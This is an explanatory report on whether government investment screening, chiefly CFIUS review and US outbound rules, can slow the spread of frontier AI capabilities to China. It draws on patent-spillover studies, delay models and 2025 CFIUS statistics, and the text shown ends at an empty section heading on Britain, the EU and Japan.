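# Can investment screening slow the spread of frontier AI capabilities?

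## What is investment screening, and what would slowing the spread of AI mean?

Investment screening is a government's power to review cross-border investments on security grounds and to restrict them, attach conditions or undo them. The number of economies with a screening regime rose from 21 in 2016 to 52 in 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

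Governments now apply investment screening to artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival state will obtain frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), or the means to build it, by buying into the companies that have it or by drawing on foreign investors' money. The United States and China are the main parties. Whether screening can slow the spread of AI between them depends on what a deal can transfer across a border and on how else a rival could get the same thing. This is a narrower question than whether screening is good policy.

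Inbound screening is the review of foreign investment coming into a country. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, conducts these reviews. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes the kind of deal that inbound screening is meant to catch. Kateeva, founded in 2008 by MIT-trained scientists, built inkjet printers for manufacturing OLED screens. American venture funds were reluctant to fund its expansion, and in 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL. Over the following years, the founders and senior engineers began to leave, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to shift to China. In an inbound review, officials would assess whether a round like this one risks such an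 outcome, ideally before the money arrives.

Outbound screening limits what a country's own investors may finance abroad. Suppose a Californian venture fund wants to buy a tenth of a Beijing start-up that trains language models. Inbound review does not apply, because no foreign investor is acquiring anything American. An American executive order of 2023 might apply. According to the OECD's *Managing security implications of international investment*, the order prohibits some investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies and requires investors to report others.

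### What can spread, and what a deal can carry

The term "AI" covers several different things that can spread across borders, and investing gives a foreign investor access to only some of them.

Model weights are a file of the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. A buyer who takes over a developer gets the weights along with the company, but a minority shareholder ordinarily does not get a copy. Someone can also steal the weights without investing in the developer.

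Know-how is the practical knowledge of how to build and train models, much of it unwritten. It can pass through an investment even when the stake is small. Paine and colleagues conclude from studies of venture capital that such knowledge moves through board access, technical collaboration and close observation of a company's work. It also moves with people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023)

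A study of how cheaper training spreads AI capabilities observed that leading developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, so efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

A buyer that takes over a whole company gains its researchers, though they can resign afterwards. A minority stake doesn't transfer any staff. Holding shares doesn't give an investor chips, but buying a chip designer, a chip factory or a maker of chipmaking tools can give it the capacity to produce them. Every investment provides money, and venture capitalists usually add advice and contacts, so an American stake in a Chinese developer might also transfer some know-how.

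### What counts as slower

The delay from screening is how much later a rival reaches a given capability than it would have without screening. Nobody observes when the rival would have reached it otherwise. For example, to say that blocking the Kateeva round would have slowed Chinese display makers by a year, one would have to know when BOE and TCL would have had comparable printers anyway.

The number of blocked deals does not measure how much screening slows the spread of AI. Across the countries for which UNCTAD compiled data, governments rejected 60 of 9,503 screened projects and changed or attached conditions to another 221. Fifty of the 60 rejections came from Moldova, whose screening extends to investments already in operation. The United States accounted for two, out of 325 cases in 2024. Screening could have a large effect even with few rejections because, as both UNCTAD and Paine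 and colleagues point out, some investors never propose deals they expect to be rejected. Blocking a deal could also have little effect, since the buyer may hire the target's engineers instead.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models is another, separate quantity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). Its method estimates each model's ability from the benchmark tasks it solves, then compares the dates at which the two countries reached the same level. The result depends a good deal on which benchmarks are used. On those DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Epoch AI, a research group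 with its own index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

A follower could be eight months behind the leader whether screening had added six months to the lag or none. The lag can also grow because the leader sped up while the follower's progress stayed the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes this calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from catch-up time (how many months the leader could stop work and still be ahead). The two differ partly because followers learn from leaders. In the paper's model, diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. Effective screening would lower that fraction, so the follower would reach a given capability later than it would have without screening, whatever the measured lag.

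### How delay adds up

Two rules are enough for a rough estimate of delay. Each input arrives by its fastest open route, and when inputs are pursued in parallel, the capability arrives with the last necessary one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses the same arithmetic to study developers who keep a powerful model's weights private, and concludes that withholding a model delays only the actors that lack other routes to a comparable capability. The same reasoning applies to blocking a deal.

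Suppose a rival needs know-how and chips. All the numbers in this example are invented. Getting the know-how would take 4 months through investment, 6 through hiring or 9 through publications. Getting the chips would take 10 months through imports or 18 through domestic production.

| What the government closes | Know-how arrives (month) | Chips arrive (month) | Capability arrives (month) | Delay (months) |
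|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Investment | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Investment and hiring | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Chip imports | 4 | 18 | 18 | 8 |

Closing the investment route means the rival learns what it needs two months later, but this doesn't delay the capability because the rival would have spent those months waiting for chips anyway. Closing imports moves the capability from month 10 to month 18. The result depends entirely on which input arrives last. If the rival had already owned enough chips, it would have been waiting for know-how, and closing the investment route would have delayed the capability by the full two months.

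*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a version of this problem, in which a state wants a first batch of nuclear weapons as soon as possible and an opponent wants to delay it. The model scores the opponent's choices by the time they add to the whole project. It shows that the best task to delay is not always on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. In one illustration, delaying any single critical task sets the project back two weeks, while a task with two weeks of slack (time to spare before it holds anything up) can be delayed by six weeks, which sets the project back four. Know-how in the invented example has six months of slack. If a government could close all three routes to it, and the rival had to work everything out alone by month 14, the capability would arrive four months late.

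In their case study, the proliferator could choose among three ways of enriching uranium, and would switch after seeing what the opponent had done. All three included a step called cascade loading, which remained a weak point however much effort the opponent spent. A government trying to slow AI would likewise do best to find an input that its rival needs whichever method it chooses.

The example leaves out a good deal, including the fact that inputs can partly replace one another. Better training methods, for instance, let a developer manage with fewer chips. Suppose good know-how halves the number of chips the rival needs, and half the chips arrive by month 5. The rival then reaches the capability at month 5 with investment open and at month 6 with it closed, so closing investment causes a one-month delay where the table shows none.

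Routes also reinforce one another. An investor with a board seat learns which engineers are worth hiring, and an engineer who has done the work can understand a terse publication, so closing one route may slow the others. Commey's model assumes that routes are independent and does not account for shocks that hit several at once, such as a diplomatic crisis that ends investment, visas and chip sales in the same month. A rival can counteract the slowdown by spending more on whatever is holding it back, as the proliferator does in the model of Brown and colleagues.

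Uncertainty about the times themselves also changes the answer. If each invented figure is an average and each route has a constant monthly chance of success, independent of the others, as Commey assumes, then the capability arrives after 6.9 months on average with every route open. This is sooner than before because the rival uses whichever route succeeds first. Closing investment raises the average to 7.7 months, and closing imports raises it to 18.2. Closing investment now adds a little under a month because the chips sometimes arrive early and leave the rival waiting for know-how. That is still far less than closing imports adds. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* studies the nuclear problem with uncertain task times and considers both plans fixed in advance and plans that adapt to news about the project. Screening is closer to the adaptive kind, because governments decide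 deal by deal.

### Five conditions

Five conditions must hold for screening to delay any one input. Even then, the rival gets the capability as a whole later only if it ends up waiting for that input.

1. The asset travels through the deal. A board seat can carry know-how, but a theft of weights involves no deal for anyone to review.

2. The law covers the deal. Until a reform in 2018, Paine and colleagues explain, CFIUS could not reach the non-controlling stakes that venture investors typically take.

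3. The government learns of the deal. Filing is voluntary for most transactions, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025. The committee may open a review of a deal that nobody filed, but somebody has to notice it first.

4. The remedy works. Conditions on a deal have to keep the investor away from the sensitive material in practice, and an order to sell has to come early enough. A forced sale takes back the shares and leaves the investor with whatever its engineers have already learned.

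5. No other route is as fast. Paine and colleagues list migration of talent, cyber espionage, academic collaboration and ordinary business partnerships as alternatives, and AI adds distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Some capabilities need no contact with the original developer. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. If a rival only wants to run a model of a given ability, and an open one will match it in about four months, blocking an investment cannot delay that rival by much more than four months.

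## Does foreign investment carry technology back to the investor's country?

After a foreign company invests in an American start-up, firms in the investor's home country tend to patent more in the start-up's field. Whether the investment causes the increase is less clear, and the cause is hard to establish even for a single company such as Kateeva, a maker of equipment for printing displays. The research also covers technology in general, mostly from before today's AI developers existed.

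*Fencing Off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) bases its account of Kateeva partly on a conversation with Alain Harrus, the company's chief executive from 2013 to 2020. American venture funds had paid for three rounds, but by 2013 they were growing impatient because Kateeva was taking longer and needing more money than they had expected, and software companies looked like better investments. Harrus recalled that many potential investors thought it "preposterous" to build an American equipment maker for an industry whose factories were all in Asia. BOE and TCL, the Chinese display makers that led the 2016 round, were already Kateeva's customers.

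Chinese investors gained control of Kateeva's board only after the company ran into financial trouble. Kateeva withdrew a planned stock market listing in 2018, ran short of cash in late 2019 and borrowed $15 million from a Chinese finance firm to avoid bankruptcy. The loan triggered the change of control, and many executives left during the restructuring that followed.

If the US government had blocked the 2016 round, BOE and TCL would have had no shares, but they could still have bought the printers. Kateeva might have run out of money three years sooner, leaving its patents for sale and its engineers looking for work. The Chinese investment probably kept the technology in development and also helped move it to China.

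### Patents before and after an investment

To look for a general pattern, Akcigit and colleagues collected data on investments in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015 by 344 corporations with venture arms, rather than independent funds, from 32 countries. These corporations backed 3,560 start-ups, about half of which obtained patents. Japanese companies supplied a quarter of the money. China's share was small, although Akcigit and colleagues noted in an earlier draft that adding 2016 and 2017 would lift it to second place, with 10.7%.

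The study uses difference-in-differences. For each country, it finds the first time one of the country's companies invested in an American start-up with patents in a given technology class. It then picks a second class in which the country never invested, but in which it had filed and cited similar numbers of patents over the previous five years. The second class is used to estimate what would have happened in the first without the investment.

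Suppose a country files 50 patents a year in each of two classes. It then invests abroad in the first class, and its filings rise to 60 a year in that class and 55 in the second. The first class would presumably have gained five anyway, so the method attributes only the other five to the investment. This is correct only if filings in the two classes would otherwise have grown equally.

In the authors' regression, this becomes:

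ln(1 + patents) = β₁ × Post + β₂ × (Post × Treated) + fixed effects + error

Post equals 1 from the year of the investment onwards, and Treated equals 1 for the class that received it. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between classes and shocks that affect all classes in a given year. The coefficient β₂ is the difference in differences. Its estimated value is 0.171 for patents and 0.313 for citations to patents in the class, which the paper reports as increases of 17% and 31%. Since the outcome is a logarithm, the exact conversions are 19% and 37%.

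| Group | Patents: coefficient (exact increase) | Citations: coefficient (exact increase) |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign corporate investors | 0.171 (19%) | 0.313 (37%) |
| Less basic technology classes | 0.106 (11%) | 0.145 (16%) |
| More basic technology classes | 0.233 (26%) | 0.477 (61%) |
| Chinese investors only | 0.397 (49%) | 0.631 (88%) |

The increase looks smaller when measured in numbers of patents. Countries had been filing about 50 patents a year in the classes where they invested, and the gain over the comparison classes was 4.7 a year, or a little under 10%. The regression probably gives a higher percentage because it weights small and large classes equally.

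"Basic" classes are those whose patents cite more academic papers. The authors expected investors to learn more in these classes, because advanced research is harder to absorb from a distance. *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2024), a later summary, adds that the flows also appear larger in classes containing patents under a federal secrecy order.

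The Chinese estimate is the largest and the least certain. It is based on 1,940 observations, compared with 38,678 for the full sample, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 86%. The average for all investors is at the bottom of that interval.

Companies also became more likely to cite a start-up's patents after investing in it. In years when the start-up had patents to cite, the chance that its investor cited one rose by 3.7 percentage points, from about 4%. This is closer to direct evidence of learning than the national totals are, although it lacks a comparison group.

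### Does the investment cause the increase?

Akcigit and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Their main worry is that when a field becomes promising, a country's companies may both do more research in it and buy into American start-ups. The country would then patent more even if its investors learned nothing from the start-ups.

Two checks make this less likely. First, patenting in the two classes shows no significant difference in trend in the five years before an investment. The gap appears in the year of the investment and widens over the next five. Second, comparing the same technology class between an investing country and a matched country that had not invested gives similar results, although a worldwide boom in the field should have raised patenting in both.

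Neither check tests whether the investment changes what companies file without changing what they know. The data include only American patents. A foreign company that buys into an American start-up may be preparing to sell in the US, and so may start filing American patents on inventions it would previously have patented only at home. It may also cite more patents, because American applicants must disclose relevant earlier patents they know of, and an investor that has studied a start-up's patents knows of more. Some of the measured increase could therefore come from changes in filing and citation habits, though it is hard to see why these alone would produce an increase twice as large in the more basic fields.

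*Cross-Border Property Rights and the Globalization of Innovation* (Bian, Meier and Xu, 2025) takes a different approach to causation, using investment treaties. These treaties protect each country's investors in the other, for instance by setting out how to settle disputes. Countries signed them at different times, which makes it possible to see what changes after a signing. The data cover 67 million patents from more than 100 patent offices, so the study doesn't rely on American filings alone.

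After an investment treaty between two countries, each adopted more of the other's inventions, drew on more of its research and collaborated more with its inventors. In Rotman Insights Hub's *How investment treaties help ideas travel*, Xu puts the increase at 25% to 40%, depending on the measure. Collaboration grew the most and simple adoption the least. Bian and colleagues found particularly strong effects for technologies with high imitation risks. An earlier draft, *Cross-border institutions and the globalization of innovation*, reports larger effects for countries that were technologically behind.

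Evidence from treaties better shows that investment moves technology, since a treaty covers many industries and governments would not usually sign one because of a single promising field. But they may sign treaties when relations are improving in other ways too. A treaty also protects what companies own, which makes them more willing to share technology, so blocking an investment would not simply have the opposite effect of signing a treaty.

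Foreign investment can also carry knowledge back to the US. A recent paper by Qiu finds that when American venture funds invest abroad, their networks of co-investors carry foreign start-ups' knowledge back to American companies. Xu argues that a country that restricts foreign investment to stop leaks also makes it harder to learn from others.

### What changed after the 2018 law

If investment carries technology, restricting investment should reduce the flow. A 2018 US law that extended security review to some minority stakes can be used to test this, because it affected some industries much more than others. In *Not on Terra Firma* (2025), Fiona Paine compared the heavily affected industries with the rest. Paine and colleagues summarise the results.

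After the law, Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the affected industries than in the comparison industries. Some of this drop may have had other causes. *Chinese Investments in US Startups Drop Amid Wider Scrutiny of Tech Deals* (Brody) cites figures from the research firm Rhodium Group showing that Chinese start-up investment began to fall in May 2018, three months before the law was signed. Investors may have anticipated the law. Chinese direct investment of all kinds had also fallen by about 90% between 2016 and 2018. Paine's comparison accounts for any decline that affected all industries equally, but not for one that was worse in sensitive industries for reasons unrelated to the law, such as general political tension.

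The best evidence on technology itself comes from biotechnology. Paine studied pairs of American and Chinese start-ups working on similar therapies that shared a Chinese investor. Before the law, when the American company was further along in development, the Chinese one tended to be as well. After the law, this correlation weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind.

Drug development is a better measure of delay than patents because it tracks progress towards a working product. The law cost American biotech companies money, which alone should have slowed them and narrowed the gap. The gap widened instead, which counts against the financial loss as the explanation. But the weakest American projects may have dropped out, leaving a faster group for comparison. Paine and colleagues accept that such studies cannot prove the law prevented a harmful transfer. Their reported results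 also don't give the added lag in months.

### What the restrictions cost

The number of start-ups receiving venture funding in the affected industries fell by about 10%. Other investors must have pulled back too, because Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of rounds. Even if nobody replaced them, a 39% drop in their activity would directly account for only about four of those ten percentage points.

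American venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in American start-ups by about 29%, relative to what they invested abroad. The cut was larger for firms that had done more deals with Chinese partners. One reason is that Chinese investors had also given start-ups access to the Chinese market, and without it some companies became less attractive to other investors. American biotech start-ups with a Chinese investor had been 22% more likely to register a drug trial in China.

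Start-ups that had already taken Chinese money also found it harder to raise their next round, especially if a long time had passed since the last one. Paine and colleagues suggest that new investors had trouble judging these companies and saw the loss of an earlier backer as a bad sign.

The effects extended to research, as biotech companies with Chinese investors became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to other firms, particularly the riskier projects. Across the affected industries, start-ups raising their first round became less innovative on average. Start-ups with Chinese backing had been as innovative as others, so their absence does not explain the decline.

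These drawbacks also affect the technological lead that screening is supposed to protect. If American companies abandon projects for lack of money, the lead can shrink without the rival advancing any faster.

### A model of the trade-off

Akcigit and colleagues built a model to weigh the technology leaks against the lost capital. In each industry, one American and one foreign company compete, and one may lead the other by one or more technological steps, each worth a 5.6% gain in productivity. American entrepreneurs have ideas that would advance the American leader's technology another step, but they need outside money. Domestic investors fund 9.3% of these ideas. The rest are lost unless the lagging foreign competitor chooses to invest, which it can do if the cost is low enough.

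In the model, a foreign company that invests in an American start-up initially falls another step behind, because the start-up uses the money to improve on existing American technology. In return, the investor gets half the start-up's profits and picks up American knowledge an average of 0.55 times a year instead of 0.5, an increase based on the rise of about 10% in patent numbers. Each pickup normally closes one step of the gap, with a 2.5% chance of closing all of it.

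The government can raise or lower the cost of foreign investment. It has a reason to do so because foreign stakes create a security risk that the companies ignore when they make deals:

Security cost = χ × (amount of foreign investment)² × national output

Here χ sets the size of the risk. Because the investment amount is squared, each additional foreign-backed company adds more to the cost than the last.

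Nobody has measured the security cost of foreign stakes, so the model uses US spending on nuclear weapons as a stand-in. The US spent about 1.6% of GDP on developing and deploying them in the five decades after the Second World War. If foreign stakes impose a security cost of that size, the best policy in the model is to cut barriers to foreign investment by 52%. Including maintenance and other nuclear costs brings the figure to 2.3% of GDP, and the best policy is then to raise barriers.

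The advice reverses because χ rises from 2.80 to 3.85 while the benefits of foreign capital stay the same. Each additional foreign-backed company then does 37.5% more harm to security. The growth from a little more foreign investment is worth the added risk at the lower value of χ but not at the higher one, where the country does better with less.

The paper treats 2.3% as a high bar and concludes that, for most estimates, the US should attract more foreign investment. This conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with nuclear weapons. The harm from foreign stakes in a country's start-ups could be far smaller than what it spent to deter a nuclear attack or, for a few technologies, larger. The model also applies one level of barriers to the whole economy, whereas governments can screen AI deals strictly and leave most others alone.

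The learning rates are more useful for estimating delay. At 0.5 pickups a year, the foreign company gains a step from American knowledge every 24 months on average. Investing raises the rate to 0.55 and shortens the interval to about 22 months, so blocking the investment delays each step by about two months. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that spillovers from Chinese investments are two to three times the average. If that means investment raises the learning rate by 20% to 30% instead of 10%, blocking it would delay each step by about four to five and a half months.

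This calculation is very rough. The rate of 0.5 is one choice from a wide range of estimates in earlier research, and a step in the model does not correspond to any particular AI capability. Still, the calculation suggests that a foreign stake speeds up learning that would mostly happen anyway. The few months gained would make no difference to a rival that is waiting for chips.

### How far this applies to frontier AI

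None of these results is specific to AI. The main data on corporate investors end in 2015, two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models. Patents are also a poor record of what an AI developer knows, because companies keep training methods and data secret and patents do not contain model weights. Akcigit and colleagues acknowledge that patents may miss the most sensitive work, but they point out that software patents have become common and that many technologies with military uses also have civilian ones.

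An investor could therefore learn a lot about training large models without any of it appearing in the patent data. If so, the measured effect understates how much investors learn in AI. The result for basic research supports this view, since investors seem to learn most where outsiders find it hard to follow, and leading AI developers have become more secretive. On the other hand, rivals can now study open-weight models or train on the outputs of closed ones, and in the theoretical model, a company that can learn easily without a stake gains less by buying one.

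Speed is another difference. In the patent data, the gap between the two classes is 0.068 in the year of the investment and reaches 0.224 only five years later. Patents probably lag the learning behind them, but a benefit that builds up over five years would be of limited use to a Chinese developer trying to catch up from about eight months behind. The most valuable information about a frontier model may be out of date before it reaches the investor's own products.

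The type of investor also affects how much of this evidence applies. Paine and colleagues expect corporate investors to absorb more knowledge than independent venture funds, because they work closer to the product and can use what they learn. A Chinese technology company that trains its own models would resemble the corporations in the patent study, but estimates based on those corporations would overstate what a pension fund with no engineers could pass on.

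Screening probably harms the largest AI developers less than it harms Kateeva or a small biotech company. The model assumes that domestic investors fund fewer than one in ten of the ideas that need outside money. But leading American AI companies have raised billions from American technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so losing one foreign investor would rarely stop their work. If domestic money is plentiful, strict screening can make sense in the model even when the security risk is modest, because the country gives up little by turning foreign capital away.

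Smaller AI companies may be more exposed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the leading American AI start-ups, which had then raised $21 billion between them. Only 5% of their investors were Chinese, but those investors had stakes in 20% of the companies. Funding rounds with at least one Chinese investor raised about $3 billion, or 15% of the total. Not all of that money came from China, but part of the rest would also have been at risk if American co-investors had reacted as they did after the 2018 law.

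## How do governments review foreign investment in technology companies?

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018 brought some minority stakes under review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). For technology companies, the committee's power under the law depends largely on export control lists, and a company that trains frontier models may not make anything on those lists.

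### Which stakes the committee can review

CFIUS can review any foreign investment that gives the investor control of an American company, whatever the company makes. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor uses it. An investor can have that power without owning a majority. For example, a shareholder with 30% may have it if nobody else owns much.

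For a smaller stake to come under review, the company must work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The investor must also get at least one of the rights set out in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, the right to observe its meetings or the right to nominate a member
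- a say, other than by voting shares, in major decisions about the company's critical technologies, infrastructure or personal data

eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* gives an example in which even a 4% stake is enough, because the investor has the right to observe board meetings. The committee cannot review a much larger stake if it brings neither control nor any of these rights.

Foreign investors who invest through a fund often fall outside CFIUS review. In an example from eCFR, a foreign investor sits on a venture fund's advisory board but has no control over the fund and no special access to the companies it backs, so CFIUS cannot review the investor's indirect stake. News of a company's progress does not count as technical information. In an example in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information*, a fund learns that a company has finished a prototype but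 not how it works, and this alone doesn't trigger a review.

### AI models and export control lists

The regulations define critical technologies using existing export controls, which CFIUS considers the most reliable way to identify such technologies. The controls cover weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and many civilian products with military uses. They also cover "emerging and foundational technologies", a category Congress created in 2018 so that the Commerce Department could add new fields.

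AI as such is not on the lists. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule adding the weights of closed models trained with very large amounts of computing power. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. For a developer with no listed technology, the committee's powers are much weaker:

| What the investor gets | Developer with listed technology | Developer with nothing listed |
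|---|---|---|
| Control | CFIUS can review; the parties must file if exporting the technology to the investor would need a licence | CFIUS can review; filing is usually voluntary |
| 10% and a board seat | Same as above | CFIUS can review only if the company qualifies through infrastructure or personal data |
| 10% and no special rights | CFIUS cannot review | CFIUS cannot review |

The regulations also define protected technical information partly by what someone would need to make a critical technology. If a developer's models are not on a list, an investor could receive a detailed account of how the developer trains them without triggering this part of the rules. This is a serious gap because training methods are the kind of know-how that investors are most likely to gain through an investment.

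In practice, the gap is probably narrower than it looks in the table. Many AI companies qualify for another reason, such as having controlled encryption software or health information about more than a million people. The committee can then review a foreign investor's board seat even if the government's real worry is the models. A 2022 executive order directs the committee to consider a deal's effect on American leadership in AI, but it applies only to deals the committee already has the power to review.

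The Commerce Department could close much of the gap by listing the models. According to the eCFR, if the department lists a technology after the parties sign a deal but before it closes, they don't have to file, although CFIUS may still be able to review the stake.

### One deal from filing to decision

Suppose an American start-up designs AI chips and trains its own models. It needs a licence to export its chip designs to China, but not to Japan. A company based in Tokyo agrees to buy 10% of the start-up and appoint one director. A Chinese citizen holds 30% of the Tokyo company's votes.

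The parties to a deal must file if the start-up would need a licence to export its technology to the investor or to anyone with a large enough voting interest in the investor. In the regulation's example, a 25% holder counts. They must file at least 30 days before closing. Parties must also file when a company largely owned by a foreign government buys a substantial share of a business with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive data.

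Most filings are voluntary. Once the committee clears a deal, it normally cannot review the deal again unless the parties gave false information or break the conditions. Without clearance, the government can order the investor to sell even years after the deal.

The Tokyo company starts with a declaration, a short form with no fee, which the committee must answer within 30 days. The committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself or say that it cannot decide from the declaration. In 2025 it cleared 92 of 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36. It is likely to ask for one in this case because of the Chinese shareholder and the chip designs.

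The parties send a draft of the notice, receive comments in about a week and submit the final version. The committee then has 45 days to review the deal. Nine departments and White House offices, including Defense, Commerce and Justice, are full members. In 2025, Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists and engineers. According to *CFIUS at 50* (2026), an analysis of the committee's latest annual report by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, this office examines how easily a technology can be transferred and what a foreign buyer would learn from access to it.

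If concerns remain after the review, an investigation can add another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. Suppose officials conclude late in the investigation that the director could pass chip designs to the Chinese shareholder. They propose conditions that would keep technical information away from the director, and the parties need time to consider them. With the committee's permission, the parties withdraw the notice and refile it, which starts a new review.

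The committee may then clear the deal, usually with a mitigation agreement that makes the conditions binding, or the parties may abandon it. Otherwise, if the risk remains, the committee can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The President's decision may not be final. Kirkland & Ellis recount that President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, but a new review under his successor ended in a mitigation agreement.

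The declaration and two full rounds of review could take the Tokyo company 210 days, not counting time spent preparing the paperwork. Government shutdowns pause the deadlines and can add to that total. If the parties wait until the end to close the deal, the review delays by about seven months whatever the investor would have learned, even if the committee approves the deal.

### The 2025 record

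CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, compared with a peak of 440 in 2022.

| Filings and outcomes, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations | 140 |
| Notices | 207 |
| Notices that led to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61 |
| – filed again | 51 |
| – deal abandoned over security concerns | 7 |
| – deal abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Notices with mitigation measures or conditions | 25 (12%) |
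| Presidential decisions | 2 |

The two presidential orders concerned Chinese-controlled buyers that had already completed their purchases, one of them five years earlier.

Investors from China filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but a single deal can produce several notices. Each notice allows only about 90 days, so a Chinese purchase that takes 250 days of negotiation produces three, while a Japanese purchase that clears in 45 days produces one. When CFIUS counts each deal once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada have more deals than China. Canadian investors filed only 15 notices, so the 33 Chinese notices probably cover no more than 15 deals.

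Refilings also make restrictions look rarer than they are. Kirkland & Ellis count 27 notices that ended in approval with conditions, an abandoned deal or a presidential ban. That is 13% of all notices, but 16% once repeat filings are removed.

These figures are also hard to interpret. By law the committee must keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed, so outsiders cannot check what most investors wanted or where they went next. The published statistics sort companies by standard industry code, and AI doesn't have its own, so an AI developer could appear under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research. The report's assessment of whether any country is coordinating a campaign to buy critical technology companies is classified.

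Deterrence also makes it harder to judge the committee's strictness from its approval rate. Those who still file are mostly investors whose lawyers think they have a chance, which would raise the approval rate even if the committee were very strict. Chinese investors accounted for only eight of the 166 filings involving critical technology companies in 2025, down from 16 the year before, but the data do not show how much of that drop was due to screening.

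### Enforcing conditions

For an AI company, the most relevant mitigation measures CFIUS used in 2025 are separate computer networks, bans on sharing trade secrets and technical information, limits on communication with the investor, and advance approval of visits by foreign nationals. Some agreements go further and give the investor's voting rights to a government-approved American.

The company usually appoints a security officer, trains its staff and sends regular reports to the agencies that monitor the agreement. It must also report suspected violations. The agencies can inspect its premises and records, and some agreements require outside auditors. The committee can impose penalties, and it can reopen a deal after a serious breach.

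At the end of 2025 the agencies were monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. They made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. They disclosed no fines, after reporting four in 2024 for breaking agreements and one for false statements in a filing. The law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes this as a less strident approach to enforcement. Kirkland & Ellis, another law firm, thinks government shutdowns are the more likely reason for the drop in visits. But the only shutdown in 2025 lasted six weeks, too short to explain a fall of nearly half by itself, though staff shortages may have contributed.

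Governments can also discover violations too late to undo them. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and had not reported some of the incidents promptly.

Model weights are easier to keep from an investor than information shared in conversation, because the company can restrict access to the files and an auditor can check the access logs. A conversation between an engineer and a director may leave no record. The company might also want that conversation to happen, since it took the investor's money partly to get help with its product. Monitors then depend on reports from a company that has its own reasons to share information with the investor.

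### The America First Investment Policy

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a memorandum of February 2025, tells CFIUS to restrict investment from adversaries such as China in strategic industries and to make investment from allies easier, provided that the investors keep their distance from adversaries. It also calls for an end to complex, open-ended mitigation agreements with investors from adversary countries, which are costly and hard to police. For an AI company, however, a condition that expires after a year or two would be of little use if the investor kept its board seat. Without lasting conditions, the government is more likely to have to choose between approving a Chinese stake outright and blocking it.

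The memorandum also proposes, in consultation with Congress, to give CFIUS more power over new businesses that foreigners start and to limit adversaries' access to American talent, especially in AI. Currently, the committee ordinarily can't review a Chinese company's decision to open a laboratory in California and hire researchers, because the company hasn't bought an American business.

For allies, the main change is the Known Investor programme. The memorandum called for a fast track based on "objective standards", as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) notes. Treasury began a pilot in 2025 with investors that file often, and published proposed criteria in February 2026. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the criteria don't formally limit the programme to particular countries. They concern an investor's record with CFIUS and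 the investor's links to adversary countries. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026) lists ownership, management, staff and supply chains among those links.

Investors who join the CFIUS Known Investor Program will answer a long questionnaire in advance, so that officials needn't collect the same information for every deal. Members will still have to file where the law requires it, and HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) stresses that membership guarantees no particular outcome. Treasury expects to launch the full programme in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026).

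Vetting investors in advance could help slow the spread of AI if it frees staff to examine riskier deals. But reviewers find out more about the investor this way than about what it could learn from a particular company. When a fund with a clean record buys into a frontier developer, they still need to examine its access to technical information as closely as they would any other investor's.

### Britain, the EU and Japan

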